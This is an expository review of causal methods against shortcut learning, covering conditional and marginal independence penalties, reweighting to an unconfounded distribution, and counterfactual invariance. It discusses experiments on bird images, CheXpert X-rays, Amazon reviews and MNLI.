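Reimers and colleagues report a correlation of 0.858 between how biased a training set is and how far the conditional penalty outperforms the unconditional one. The published accuracies give roughly that value without these two fully biased sets, but about 0.28 with all eleven sets. The advantage of conditioning on the label grows with the bias, but nearly disappears when the training set has no counterexamples left.

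As with the synthetic images, few of the cat-and-dog networks became conditionally independent of the bias feature. The preprint's appendix reports two independence tests on them. When the share of dark dogs was 20% or lower, or 80% or higher, no run of any method passed either test.

Later experiments on other data found larger effects. Kavak and colleagues compared several conditional penalties on six datasets, again choosing the models with an unbiased validation set. In one dataset, the task is to tell which way a face is turned, and the bias feature is the direction of the light. On an unbiased test set, ordinary training on the biased data reached 60.7% and the best penalty reached 80.4%, compared with 97.6% for a network trained on unbiased data. For predicting the sex recorded in a set of face photographs, with skin tone as the bias feature, the figures were 74.4%, 86.0% and 90.4%.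 Kavak and colleagues model these tasks with a graph in which the label causes the image, so the label can take the role that the signal has in the cats-and-dogs graph.

In *Beyond Debiasing* (2023), Blunk, Penzel and colleagues, from the same group as Reimers, tried the conditional HSIC penalty on coloured handwritten digits. A quarter of the labels in this dataset are deliberately wrong, but the dataset's makers introduced these errors first and then chose each digit's colour to match its recorded label. Among digits with the same recorded label, colour therefore carries no information about shape, so a classifier that uses shape alone passes the conditional test despite the noise. The penalty raised accuracy on unbiased data from 58% to 70%; the most possible from shape alone is 75%. Blunk and colleagues found the result very sensitive to the weight of the penalty.

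## Birds on land and water backgrounds: making the bias feature useless by reweighting the data

The penalties for fur colour constrain the classifier without changing the training data. Another approach is to change how much each picture counts in training, so that the bias feature no longer predicts the label and using it doesn't improve the classifier. Makar and colleagues combine this reweighting with a penalty. Their main example is a set of bird pictures, most of which show waterbirds against water or landbirds against land.

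Their graph resembles the cats-and-dogs graph, but the arrow between the label and the signal points the other way:

```
Y → S → X ← B
Y ↔ B     (correlated through an unobserved common cause)
```

The type of bird, Y, and the background, B, both affect the picture, X, but neither causes the other. For example, moving a gull into a forest doesn't change what type of bird it is. Y affects X only through S, the bird's visible features. Makar and colleagues also assume that some function of X recovers S exactly, but we don't need to know the function.

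The direction of the arrow matters a great deal. When S causes the label, fur colour adds nothing once S is known. When the label causes S, a bird's appearance can leave some doubt about its type, and the background then helps even if the picture shows the bird perfectly. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out how much it helps on the same graph:

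```
log-odds of Y given X  =  log-odds of Y given S  +  log [ P(B | Y=1) / P(B | Y=0) ]
```

Suppose 90% of the waterbirds and 10% of the landbirds are on water. A water background then multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by nine, and a land background divides them by nine. If a bird's appearance alone gives it a 20% chance of being a waterbird, the chance is 69% on water and under 3% on land. These are the correct probabilities in the training distribution, so the best classifier for that distribution uses the background unless the bird's appearance alone determines the label.

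Matton and colleagues trained language models to grade solutions to maths problems, each followed by a sentence giving the user's opinion of the solution. One of three possible opinions appeared with 95% of the wrong solutions and 5% of the correct ones. They then reversed the pattern and measured the AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The models averaged 0.06, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which means they mostly followed the opinion.

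### The unconfounded distribution

The graph splits the probability of a picture and its label into four factors:

```
P(Y) · P(B | Y) · P(S | Y) · P(X | S, B)
```

The distributions in the family that defines risk invariance differ only in P(B | Y). In one of them, B and Y are independent. Makar and colleagues call this the unconfounded distribution and write it as P°.

The optimal classifier for P° uses only S and is also the best risk-invariant classifier (Proposition 1 in the paper). The proof starts from the graph. Without the link between Y and B, the only path from the label to the picture runs through S. Once S is known, the rest of the picture gives no more information about the label, so P°(Y | X) = P°(Y | S). A classifier can output this probability because it can compute S from X.

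The error of such a classifier depends only on how often each S occurs with each label. This frequency is P(Y) · P(S | Y), which is the same throughout the family, so the classifier is risk-invariant. If another risk-invariant classifier had a lower error on some member of the family, it would also have a lower error on P°, which is impossible because the first classifier is optimal there.

The proof fails if S can't be recovered from the picture. *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* (Makar and D'Amour, 2022) also excludes cases where the label and the bias feature interact. For example, a heart condition looks very different in a child's electrocardiogram than in an adult's, so a classifier may need the patient's age to interpret the signal at all. Age would then still be useful even if it were independent of the diagnosis.

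### Weighting the pictures

The training data don't come from P°, but weights can make them behave as if they did. Each picture gets the weight

```
u(y, b) = P(Y=y) · P(B=b) / P(Y=y, B=b)
```

which is the share its combination of label and background would have under independence, divided by the share it has in training. With equally many birds of each type and a 90% tie, the weights are as follows:

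| Picture | Share of training set | Weight | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |
| Waterbird on land | 5% | 5 | 25% |
| Landbird on water | 5% | 5 | 25% |
| Landbird on land | 45% | 0.56 | 25% |

Pictures with the same combination of bird and background have the same distribution in training as in P°, because P(X | Y, B) doesn't change across the family. A classifier's average error on waterbirds on land, for example, is therefore the same under both distributions, and only the share of such pictures differs. The weights correct the shares, so the weighted training error is an unbiased estimate of the error on P°.

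However, reweighting makes the estimate noisier. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 pictures with these weights estimate an average about as precisely as 360 unweighted ones. If the background matches the label in 99% of pictures, each rare picture has a weight of 50, and 1,000 pictures are only about as informative as 40 unweighted ones. Makar and colleagues' bound on the error after reweighting also grows with the largest weight.

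Reweighting fails when the background matches the label in 100% of the training data. The training set then contains no waterbirds on land, so the formula divides by zero and there are no pictures to weight. Makar and colleagues rule this out with an overlap assumption, which requires every combination that occurs in P° to occur in training. Kavak and colleagues state the same requirement for conditional penalties. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) notes that methods that guess the weights without labels for B also need examples that go against the pattern.

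### A penalty that suits the weighted data

The weights alone would be enough with unlimited data. To reduce the noise that comes with limited data, Makar and colleagues add a penalty on the network's representation R. The penalty uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Any function of R has one average over the pictures with land backgrounds and another over those with water backgrounds. The MMD is the largest difference between these two averages among all functions in a chosen class. If the class is rich enough, the MMD is zero only when R has the same distribution in both groups.

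There is no need to search through the functions one by one, because the squared MMD reduces to averages over pairs of pictures:

```
MMD² = mean k(land, land) + mean k(water, water) − 2 · mean k(land, water)
```

Here k is a similarity score that equals 1 for two identical representations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If R separates the pictures by background, pairs from the same group are more alike than pairs from different groups, and the result is positive. Makar and colleagues weight each pair by the product of its two pictures' weights. They multiply the weighted MMD² by an adjustable factor and add it to the weighted classification loss.

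This penalty enforces marginal independence, which the best classifier did not satisfy in the cats-and-dogs theorem. The weights remove this conflict because the background is independent of the bird's visible features in P°. If a classifier uses only those features, its output is also independent of the background. The penalty therefore rules out many classifiers that use the background, but not the best classifier.

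Without the weights, it does rule out the best one. Makar and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers in Proposition A6. The exact size they give for the unavoidable penalty relies on a step that generally holds only for two-dimensional inputs, but a simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. If a classifier's score depends only on the bird, then

```
mean score on water − mean score on land
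    = [ P(waterbird | water) − P(waterbird | land) ]
      × ( mean score of waterbirds − mean score of landbirds )
```

With a 90% tie between background and bird type, the factor in square brackets is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Forcing the difference to zero would then make the classifier worse, as it did with fur colour. After weighting, the factor is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the scores for the two types of bird can be any distance apart.

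Marginal independence in P° does not guarantee risk invariance. A classifier could be right about 90% of the birds on land and 60% of those on water, with errors equally common for both types of bird. In P°, it would label half the birds on each background "waterbird", so its predictions would be independent of the background. But if every bird moved to water, its accuracy would fall to 60%. The weighted loss is therefore still needed, because it favours classifiers that are accurate on both backgrounds. Makar and colleagues also prove that if R determines the label exactly, which real representations seldom do, and its MMD in P° is at most τ, then the error on any member of the family exceeds the error on P° by less than 2τ.

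For linear classifiers, the penalty saves data by limiting how much weight the classifier can put on the direction in which a change of background shifts the picture. This leaves fewer classifiers for training to choose from. If the background part of a picture can be three times as large as the rest, eliminating that direction lowers an upper bound on the complexity of the remaining classifiers by about two thirds, the same reduction that ten times as many pictures would give. The real saving could be smaller, because this compares two upper bounds.

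### Gulls and warblers

For the bird experiment, Makar and colleagues placed gulls and warblers from a standard collection of bird photographs on land and water backgrounds from another collection. Many of the original backgrounds were ambiguous, such as small ponds that mostly reflected trees, so they picked 200 clear land scenes and 300 clear water scenes. They made thousands of variants of these by rotating, zooming and changing the brightness. They also flipped 1% of the labels at random. The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. They repeated the experiment 20 times with new splits of the data and new pairings of birds and backgrounds.

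They first trained on data in which bird and background were unrelated. Each method then performed about equally well on every test distribution, as Proposition 1 suggests, but the networks with the MMD penalty had the highest AUROC. Since there was no bias to remove, their advantage must have come from learning more efficiently. With the original, ambiguous backgrounds, no method was clearly ahead.

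With a 90% tie between bird type and background, combining the weights with the MMD penalty did best, especially on test sets whose pattern differed most from training. Among the methods without an MMD penalty, weighting did best. In a comparison of variants, using weights in the training penalty made the largest difference. Strictly enforcing the penalty without weights produced a classifier that was fairly stable across the test sets but poor on all of them, as expected from Proposition A6.

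Unlike Reimers and colleagues, Makar and colleagues did not need unbiased validation data to choose their settings. They divided held-out training data into five parts, computed the weighted MMD on each and discarded any network whose average was significantly above zero. From the rest, they chose the network with the best weighted performance. This makes the method usable when no unbiased data is available, but the test is lenient. With only five values, a network can pass either because its MMD is small or because the estimates vary too much to show that the average is above zero.

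### Detecting pneumonia when sex is a shortcut

The other experiment uses chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public dataset. The label is whether the patient has pneumonia or no abnormal finding, and the bias feature is the patient's recorded sex. Makar and D'Amour, who used the same task in their follow-up, excluded patients with other lung conditions because these can look like pneumonia. That left 21,232 X-ray studies.

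To create the bias, the researchers removed many of the healthy women from the training data. In the follow-up's version, 30% of the remaining patients have pneumonia, 90% of those with pneumonia are women, and 90% of the healthy patients are men. The weights are then about 0.4 for a woman with pneumonia and 6.6 for a man with pneumonia.

Makar and colleagues tested each method on data where sex and pneumonia were correlated as in training ("no shift") and on data where they were uncorrelated ("shift"). The table gives the average AUROC over five runs, with standard errors in brackets. Rex is an earlier method that penalises differences in error between groups of examples.

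| Method | Shift | No shift |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and MMD penalty | 0.75 (0.006) | 0.85 (0.007) |
| Conditional MMD penalty, no weights | 0.71 (0.024) | 0.73 (0.05) |
| Marginal MMD penalty, no weights | 0.70 (0.013) | 0.75 (0.033) |
| Weights only | 0.69 (0.019) | 0.86 (0.01) |
| Ordinary training | 0.62 (0.066) | 0.71 (0.063) |
| Rex | 0.57 (0.036) | 0.60 (0.038) |

The combined method has the highest score under shift. Its lead of 0.06 over weighting alone is about three standard errors, so the penalty probably helped. Its lead of 0.04 over the conditional penalty is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

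None of the weighted networks is close to risk-invariant. A classifier that used only the signs of pneumonia would have the same AUROC in both columns, but AUROC drops by 0.10 with the combined method and by 0.17 with weighting alone. The conditional penalty gives the most stable result, with a drop of 0.02, though its AUROC is lower.

Ordinary training scores 0.71 when the test data have the same pattern as the training data, against 0.86 for weighting alone. This is strange, because with enough data and training it should do best there. The network in the table was perhaps undertrained, which would make it a weak baseline. Makar and colleagues trained for only ten passes through the data. When Makar and D'Amour trained for 50 passes in the follow-up, the ordinary network did best on the training pattern, though its performance fell quickly as the pattern changed.

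Müller and Berens (2026) provide an independent check on weighting in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They used CheXpert to detect fluid around the lungs, with sex again as the bias feature and a 95% tie between sex and the label. On test data with the tie reversed, ordinary training had an AUROC of 0.46. Repeating the rare combinations more often in training, which has much the same effect as weighting them, raised it to 0.84, and adding their best penalty raised it to 0.85. On eye scans with an artificial distortion as the bias feature, adding the same penalty helped more, raising the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98. Their penalties make two parts of the representation independent of each other, so these figures don't directly test the penalty of Makar and colleagues.

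### Why did the conditional penalty do worse?

Conditional independence given the label is a valid goal on this graph because the only open path between B and S runs through Y, and conditioning on Y blocks it. In the cats-and-dogs graph, a noisy label left the path through S open, so even a classifier that ignored fur colour could fail the test. Here, the randomness between Y and S doesn't cause that problem. Makar and D'Amour show that any classifier that passes the test is risk-invariant, and that the best risk-invariant classifier passes. With unlimited data, a strict conditional penalty would therefore lead to the same classifier as reweighting.

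Makar and colleagues suspect that small training batches cause the problem. The conditional penalty compares the two groups separately for each label, so in a batch of 16 pictures where 10% have the positive label, one of the comparisons uses only about two pictures. The follow-up's pneumonia experiment used batches of 64 X-rays. Each would contain about 17 women with pneumonia and only two men with pneumonia, so half of the penalty's comparisons would depend on those two men.

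The bird data support this explanation. With batches of 16, the conditional penalty was far less accurate than the weighted method, and its AUROC varied more from run to run at every batch size. But the weighted penalty has a similar weakness. In the pneumonia batches, the same two men receive about 30% of the total weight assigned to men. Makar and D'Amour acknowledge that very uneven groups make the weights unstable, and they recommend choosing between the two penalties case by case.

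The comparison also changes both the penalty and the weighting, because the networks with the conditional penalty had no weights in their classification loss. Training a network with a weighted loss and a conditional penalty would show how much each change contributed. The results are compatible with the success of conditional penalties on crosses and squares, because Reimers and colleagues compared them with marginal penalties on unweighted data. In the pneumonia table, conditional and marginal penalties on unweighted data perform nearly equally under shift.

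### Weights without labels for the background

Makar and colleagues' method needs the value of B for every training picture. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) estimates the weights without it. It uses the weight 1/P(y | b), which differs from u(y, b) only by the factor P(y), so the two have the same effect when the classes are equally common.

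To estimate P(y | b), they train a deliberately biased classifier for a short time, with a loss that favours whatever is easiest to learn. If the classifier relies entirely on the bias feature, the probability it gives to the correct label is roughly P(y | b). For a picture of a waterbird on land, it would give the label "waterbird" a low probability, so the picture would get a high weight. They cap the weights because a probability near zero would otherwise produce an enormous weight. If only 0.5% of the examples go against the pattern, those examples need about 200 times the weight of the others, and a cap of 200 did work best in a test on digits with coloured backgrounds.

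In one experiment, the label was whether a person in a photograph had blond hair, and the bias feature was sex. When 0.5% of the training pictures went against the pattern, the method raised test accuracy from 77.4% to 87.5%. Weights computed from the true values of B gave 86.5%. On small images of objects with various kinds of corruption, accuracy was 28.0% with ordinary training, 45.8% with estimated weights and 36.5% with true weights. If the estimated weights helped only by approximating the true ones, they should not do 9 points better, so something else must also be helping. Do and colleagues note that the results depend on the cap and on how long the biased classifier trains, and that both are hard to set when the strength of the bias is unknown.

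Wrong labels are a more serious problem for these methods. In the earlier example with 10% of the labels wrong, half of the dark-furred animals labelled "dog" were really cats. With the same numbers, half of the pictures labelled as waterbirds on land would show landbirds, and reweighting multiplies the influence of these mislabelled pictures. Knowing the background of every picture does not help, because the error is in the bird's label.

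Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured this on Waterbirds, a standard benchmark of the same kind. They report accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier did worst on. Ordinary training reached 62.6%. Group DRO, which uses the background label of every training picture and gives more weight to the combination with the highest loss, reached 90.6%, but only 52.2% after they flipped 30% of the training labels. Their method needs background labels only for a small validation set with correct bird labels. It gives a high weight to training pictures that resemble the validation pictures from the rare combination with the same label, so a landbird on land mislabelled as a waterbird gets little weight because it doesn't look like a waterbird on land. This method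 reached 90.9% with the original labels and 85.3% with the flipped ones.

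## Product and film reviews: the right test depends on whether the text causes the label

Two tasks that predict a label from text can look almost the same but have opposite causal directions. Veitch and colleagues compare predicting whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful, where the text causes the label, with predicting how many stars a film reviewer gave, where the label causes the text.

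For product reviews, changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" shouldn't change the predicted helpfulness, so the bias feature B is the tone of the review. For film reviews, replacing Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, with Hugh Grant, a romance actor, shouldn't change the predicted rating, so B is the genre of the film. Practitioners call such edits stress tests, and a counterfactually invariant classifier would pass all of them. Veitch and colleagues' main theorem gives the independence test that such a classifier must pass in each task, and the two tests are different.

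### Three parts of a review

They divide the text X into three parts according to how each part relates to B and to the label Y:

| Part of the text | Example for helpfulness votes | Example for film ratings |
|---|---|---|
| X_notB, which B does not affect | facts about sizing | "boring", "masterpiece" |
| X_notY, which has no causal link to Y | exclamation marks that readers ignore | "haunted house" |
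| X_both, which B affects and which has a causal link to Y | extra detail from an enthusiastic reviewer | "hilarious", if only fans of a comedy write it |

The two causal graphs differ only in the arrows next to Y:

```
votes (causal):          X_notB → Y ← X_both ← B → X_notY
ratings (anti-causal):   X_notB ← Y → X_both ← B → X_notY

in both:                 Y ↔ B     (confounding or selection)
```

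The theorem requires only that X_notB exists, so nobody has to work out which words belong to which part. Veitch and colleagues prove that X_notB exists whenever B has discrete values. They also prove that a classifier is counterfactually invariant exactly when its output depends on X_notB alone. Any independence between X_notB and B therefore also holds between the output and B, and the graph shows which independences hold.

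### Which test fits which graph

Theorem 3.2 covers three situations:

| Direction | Source of the tie between B and Y | An invariant classifier satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-causal | confounding, selection or both | f(X) ⟂ B given Y |
| Causal | confounding only | f(X) ⟂ B |
| Causal | selection only, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) ⟂ B given Y |

For film ratings, every path from X_notB to B starts with X_notB ← Y, so conditioning on the rating Y blocks them all, whether the association between Y and B comes from confounding or selection. Without conditioning, the path through that association is open. For example, if fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror films, words of praise will be more common in reviews of romantic comedies, and a classifier that uses only those words will fail the marginal test.

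For helpfulness votes with confounding, the paths from X_notB to B are X_notB → Y ← common cause → B and X_notB → Y ← X_both ← B. The label Y is a common effect on both paths, so both are closed unless we condition on it. The marginal test is therefore the right one, and the conditional test can reject a classifier that completely ignores tone.

For example, suppose half the reviews are about books and half are about clothing, and half of each group are detailed. All the book reviews are cheerful and all the clothing reviews are gloomy. A review has a 10% chance of being voted helpful, plus 50 percentage points if it is detailed and 30 if it is about a book. A classifier that predicts "helpful" exactly when a review is detailed does so for half of the cheerful reviews and half of the gloomy ones, so it passes the marginal test. But among the reviews that readers voted helpful, it predicts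 "helpful" for 69% of the cheerful ones (90/130) and 86% of the gloomy ones (60/70). The gloomy reviews don't get the 30 points for being about a book, so those voted helpful are more likely to be detailed.

When the text causes the label, selection requires the opposite test from confounding. Using the dataset means conditioning on inclusion, which is a common effect of Y and B. This opens the path X_notB → Y → inclusion ← B, and conditioning on Y closes it. However, conditioning on Y would also open X_notB → Y ← X_both ← B, which is why the theorem requires the association to be purely spurious. If confounding and selection are both present in this causal direction, the selection path is open without conditioning on Y and the confounding path is open with it, so neither test is reliable.

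The formal definition of "purely spurious" is slightly too weak for this step. Suppose tone and detail are independent, readers find a review helpful if it is either detailed or cheerful, and the text shows the tone perfectly. Once we know the tone and the detail, the text adds nothing about the label, so the definition is satisfied even though tone affects the label. But half of the cheerful helpful reviews are detailed, compared with all of the gloomy helpful ones, so a classifier that uses only detail fails the conditional test. The proof requires that there be no arrow from X_both to Y.

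In fairness research, B might be sex or race, and counterfactual invariance is called counterfactual fairness. Veitch and colleagues point out that a classifier that is fair in this sense satisfies demographic parity on some causal graphs and equalized odds on others, so the choice between these two criteria depends partly on how the data arose.

### Moving to a new dataset

The theorem describes how an invariant classifier behaves on the training data, but a developer also wants to know how well it will perform on other data. Veitch and colleagues consider new datasets with the same causal graph and the same share of each label, but a different confounder distribution or selection rule. For instance, books might be rare in training and common in deployment.

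Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which the best invariant classifier for the training data is also the best invariant classifier for such a dataset. With squared error or cross-entropy as the loss, the best invariant classifier outputs the expected label given X_notB, so the proof has to show that this expectation stays the same. In the anti-causal case, it follows from Bayes' rule:

```
P(Y | X_notB)  ∝  P(X_notB | Y) · P(Y)
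```

The first factor describes how people with a given opinion write, which doesn't change, and the second is fixed by assumption. Nearly the same argument applies to the causal direction with purely spurious selection.

Confounding in the causal direction needs another assumption, that the confounder adds to the label separately from the text:

```
Y = g(X_notB) + h(confounder) + noise
```

A new mix of products could then only shift all the predictions by a constant, and the fixed share of each label rules out even that. Without this assumption, the result can fail. Suppose readers prefer detailed reviews of books but short reviews of clothing, so that 80% of the reviews with the preferred length get a helpful vote, compared with 20% of the others. Half of all reviews are detailed. If 80% of the reviews are about books, predicting "helpful" for the detailed ones is right 68% of the time.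 If only 20% are about books, the same prediction is right 32% of the time, although half of all reviews are still helpful. This failure can't be detected from a training set with a single mix of products.

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to text from several sources, such as clinical notes from two hospitals. In one example, a hospital's training notes were chosen to include many mentions of substance abuse. A classifier that recognises the hospital's style will then overestimate how often its ordinary notes mention the problem. Tan and colleagues show that any invariant classifier, not just the best one, has the same error when the correlation between source and label changes but the share of each label doesn't. In the anti-causal case, the argument is the same as for the birds.

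They train models to pass the conditional test in both causal directions, although Theorem 3.2 requires the marginal test when the text causes the label and the correlation comes from confounding. In their benchmark of nineteen training methods, removing the correlation between source and label from the training data remained a strong baseline. This fits the pneumonia results, where weighting also helped.

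### When invariance is the safest choice

Theorem 4.2 compares the best invariant classifier only with other invariant classifiers. Theorem 4.4 compares it with every classifier, judging each by its error on its worst possible dataset. The classifier with the lowest such error is not, in general, the invariant one.

Veitch and colleagues prove this with an example in which the whole text is a single yes-or-no feature, present only when Y and B are both 1. The feature could be the word "hilarious", written only in favourable reviews of comedies. In every dataset, any review containing the word is favourable. But an invariant classifier can't use the word, because it would disappear if the film had been a horror film, so the classifier can only output the average rating. A classifier that treats "hilarious" as a sign of a favourable review never does worse and usually does better.

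The same drawback arises with helpfulness votes. Enthusiastic reviewers add detail that makes their reviews more helpful in every setting, but an invariant classifier has to ignore it. Whether this is acceptable depends on why the tone should not matter. A shop that only wants accurate predictions has no reason to discard the detail.

The best invariant classifier has the lowest worst-case error if the association is purely spurious, the conditions of Theorem 4.2 hold, and each value of B occurs with at least two labels. Veitch and colleagues explain informally that if using B helps a classifier when B and Y are positively correlated, it will hurt when the correlation is negative. For two labels in the anti-causal case, Makar and colleagues' argument about the birds gives the same result, because no classifier beats the invariant one when B and Y are independent, and the invariant one has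 the same error on every dataset in the family.

### Penalties on Amazon reviews

Theorem 3.2 suggests a training method that identifies which graph describes the data and penalises violations of the matching test. Veitch and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning BERT, a language model, for each task. They measured dependence with marginal and conditional versions of the maximum mean discrepancy, as in the bird and X-ray experiments, but applied them to the classifier's output.

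Their most direct test uses artificial counterfactuals. They took the first twenty tokens of reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, and predicted whether the rating was high (four or five stars) or low. For each review, a coin flip, B, decided which of two meaningless suffixes they attached to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". (The main text says the altered words were "the" and "a"; the appendix says "and" and "the".) They then resampled the reviews so that B agreed with the label 30% of the time, so a classifier could reach 70% accuracy in training from the suffixes alone.

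Swapping the suffixes produces exactly the review that would have existed if the coin had landed the other way. The reviewers wrote the text to explain their ratings, so the data are anti-causal and the conditional penalty should work better. The swap changed the predicted label for as few as 1.4% of the reviews with the conditional penalty and as few as 2.8% with the marginal penalty. If these figures cover all 3,699 test reviews, that is about 52 and 104 changed predictions.

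The marginal penalty could also stabilize the predicted probabilities, but only when it was strong enough to greatly reduce accuracy, as expected when B and the label are correlated. A classifier that gives every review the same answer would pass both the marginal test and the stress test.

The conditional penalty was easier to apply here than on the X-rays, where each batch contained about two men with pneumonia. Veitch and colleagues used batches of 1,024 reviews, so with these proportions even the rarest combination of suffix and label would appear in about 150 reviews per batch.

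Their other tests use real language. B is the tone of the review, approximated by its star rating. In the causal task, the label is whether the review received many "helpful" votes. In the anti-causal task, the label is whether the product has the category tag "Clothing", a tag that boots, for example, typically lack. The researchers set the agreement between B and the label to 30% in both training sets. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

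In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction made the classifier less sensitive to the adjective swaps. On the anti-causal task, the marginal penalty made it more sensitive than it was with no penalty. The classifier may have given B a compensating weight, as in the example with fur colour, so that changing B changes the output. The swaps are a limited test because a customer who disliked the shoes would have written a different review, not the same one with other adjectives.

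To test the classifiers on new data, the researchers built test sets in which tone and label agreed more often than in the training set, where they agreed 30% of the time. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as agreement rose, and on helpfulness votes it was worse than chance once agreement reached 80%. The matched penalties gave the best accuracy on the shifted data but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set.

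The helpfulness labels don't quite fit the confounding explanation, because tone affects them directly through the labelling rule rather than through an unobserved common cause. To correlate tone with helpfulness, Veitch and colleagues counted a review as helpful if its number of votes exceeded a threshold, and set different thresholds for positive and negative reviews. The marginal test is still correct, because the label remains a common effect of the text and the tone. But a threshold on a vote count generally doesn't have the additive form that Theorem 4.2 requires, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the good results on the shifted test sets.

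The last experiment uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators were given a label and wrote the second sentence to fit it, which makes the task anti-causal. They often used words such as "not" when writing contradictions, so Veitch and colleagues took the presence of a negation word as B. Whether a classifier should ignore negation is a separate question. They measured accuracy on the worst of the six combinations of label and negation. The conditional penalty raised this worst-group accuracy well above the level reached by ordinary training, with only a small loss in overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty did not improve it. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier predicted the same label for every pair, and its worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

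### Passing the test without being invariant

These penalties don't guarantee invariance, because a classifier can pass the matching test without being invariant. Veitch and colleagues give two reasons. The test compares distributions of outputs, whereas invariance must hold for each review. An effect of B on the output can also go undetected if the graph omits a common cause of B and the text, or if some value of B never occurs in training.

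*Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) shows that an output can be independent of a feature without being counterfactually invariant to it. In its simplest example, two fair coins are flipped, and the output is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The output is independent of the first coin, yet turning that coin over always changes the output.

A classifier can behave in the same way. Suppose it predicts "helpful" for cheerful reviews with an even number of words and gloomy reviews with an odd number. If half the reviews with each combination of tone and label have an even number of words, the classifier predicts "helpful" for half of each group and passes both tests. But if we change a review's tone and keep its length, the prediction always changes. Now let the classifier use this rule for some share of the reviews and use only the word count for the rest. The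 tests give the same result for any share from 0% to 100%. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that, for a classifier with two possible outputs, no set of independences limits how often changing B changes the output.

They also prove that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, those with exact invariance have measure zero, so a model picked at random would almost never be invariant. This is weaker evidence against the penalties than it sounds, because trained networks are not picked at random, and a classifier whose answer changes for one review in a thousand would count as a failure by this standard.

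In the anti-causal graph, independence alone doesn't limit how many of a classifier's answers can change when B is switched, but accuracy does. If a classifier with two possible answers passes the conditional test and is right 90% of the time, it would still be right 90% of the time with every B switched, because the switch leaves the true labels unchanged. Any answer that changes must be wrong either before or after the switch, so at most 20% of the answers change. The word-count rule is right only half the time, so this reasoning allows all of its answers to change.

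The 1.4% flip rate that Veitch and colleagues measured is much lower than this argument guarantees, unless the classifier was more than 99% accurate. Ordinary training apparently doesn't lead BERT to odd rules like the one about word counts, which wouldn't lower the classification loss. But the researchers observed this for only one model and one kind of edit, and the independence test could not have established it. They knew the flip rate only because they could create the counterfactual reviews.

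### When the rest of the text is correlated with the tone

Another problem is that an invariant classifier can fail the test. The proofs assume that B is related to the text only through B's own effects and through the label. In their discussion section, Veitch and colleagues call this restriction on the causal structure the paper's main limitation.

Veitch and colleagues' example about helpfulness votes doesn't fit the assumption well. Product type is the common cause of tone and helpfulness, but it also affects what people write about, such as plots in book reviews and sleeves in clothing reviews. Tone doesn't cause these words, so an invariant classifier is allowed to use them. But book reviewers are more cheerful, so the words are correlated with tone, and a marginal penalty would discourage the classifier from using them. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards more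 information than necessary in such cases.

The cats-and-dogs graph violates the assumption in the same way. Fur colour doesn't affect muzzle shape, but the signal S influences fur colour through the way the photographs were collected, so shape and colour are correlated. Someone who saw only that S causes the label and that a common cause links colour and label might choose the marginal test, which the best classifier fails. If the labels are noisy, the best classifier can fail the conditional test too.

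Under Fawkes and Evans's more general rule, an invariant classifier's output is independent of B given any adjustment set. An adjustment set is a set of variables that blocks every path between B and the output except those along which B causes the output, and it contains nothing downstream of those causal paths. For film ratings, the label is an adjustment set. For votes with confounding, the empty set works, which gives the marginal test, but the label does not because it is an effect of the text.

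If product type also shapes the text, the adjustment set is the product type, so we should compare cheerful and gloomy reviews of the same kind of product. A shop can do this because it knows the type of each product. In the cats and dogs example, the adjustment set is S itself, which is not much use because anyone who could record S for every photograph would have little need for the classifier.

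Fawkes and Evans prove that, in almost all discrete causal models, a function is invariant only if it uses nothing that B affects. If B affects every variable, only constant functions are invariant. In the suffix experiment, the coin changes only a few common words, so an invariant classifier can use the rest of the review. But the tone of a real review may influence almost every sentence, which might leave an exactly invariant classifier very little text to use. In that case, a penalty that achieves approximate invariance may be more useful than one that achieves exact invariance.

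### Does the conditional test guarantee invariance in the DISCO model?

Kavak and colleagues make a stronger claim in the first version of their DISCO paper, from 2025, where they describe conditional independence as "sufficient to provide counterfactual invariance in anti-causal scenarios". Taken literally, this contradicts Fawkes and Evans.

In their causal model, a bias feature can lie on a path from the label to the image, or be tied to the label through confounding or selection. They prove that if the output is independent of all the bias features given the label, the indirect and spurious effects are both zero. The indirect effect is how the output would change if the features on the path took the values they would have had under another label. The spurious effect is the difference in output that would remain between cases with different real labels if all of them had been given the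 same label.

Both effects are differences between probabilities, which average over all the cases that share a label, or a label and a set of bias features, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If we apply the word-count rule to film reviews, with comedy and horror in place of cheerful and gloomy, both effects are zero, even though changing the genre of any single review changes the rule's answer.

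The theorem holds for averages. Fawkes and Evans similarly prove that if the label is an adjustment set, conditional independence given the label is equivalent to *distributional* invariance. Among reviews with the same label, setting B to another value would leave the proportion of each output unchanged, though it might change which reviews get which output. That is enough if we only care about error rates, but not if we want the classifier to pass a stress test on each review.

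A later version of the paper, from 2026, calls the property "causal stability" and defines it as the absence of the two effects, a definition the proof supports. It still says that Veitch and colleagues prove counterfactual invariance under more restrictive assumptions, but their theorem shows that invariance implies independence, not the reverse.

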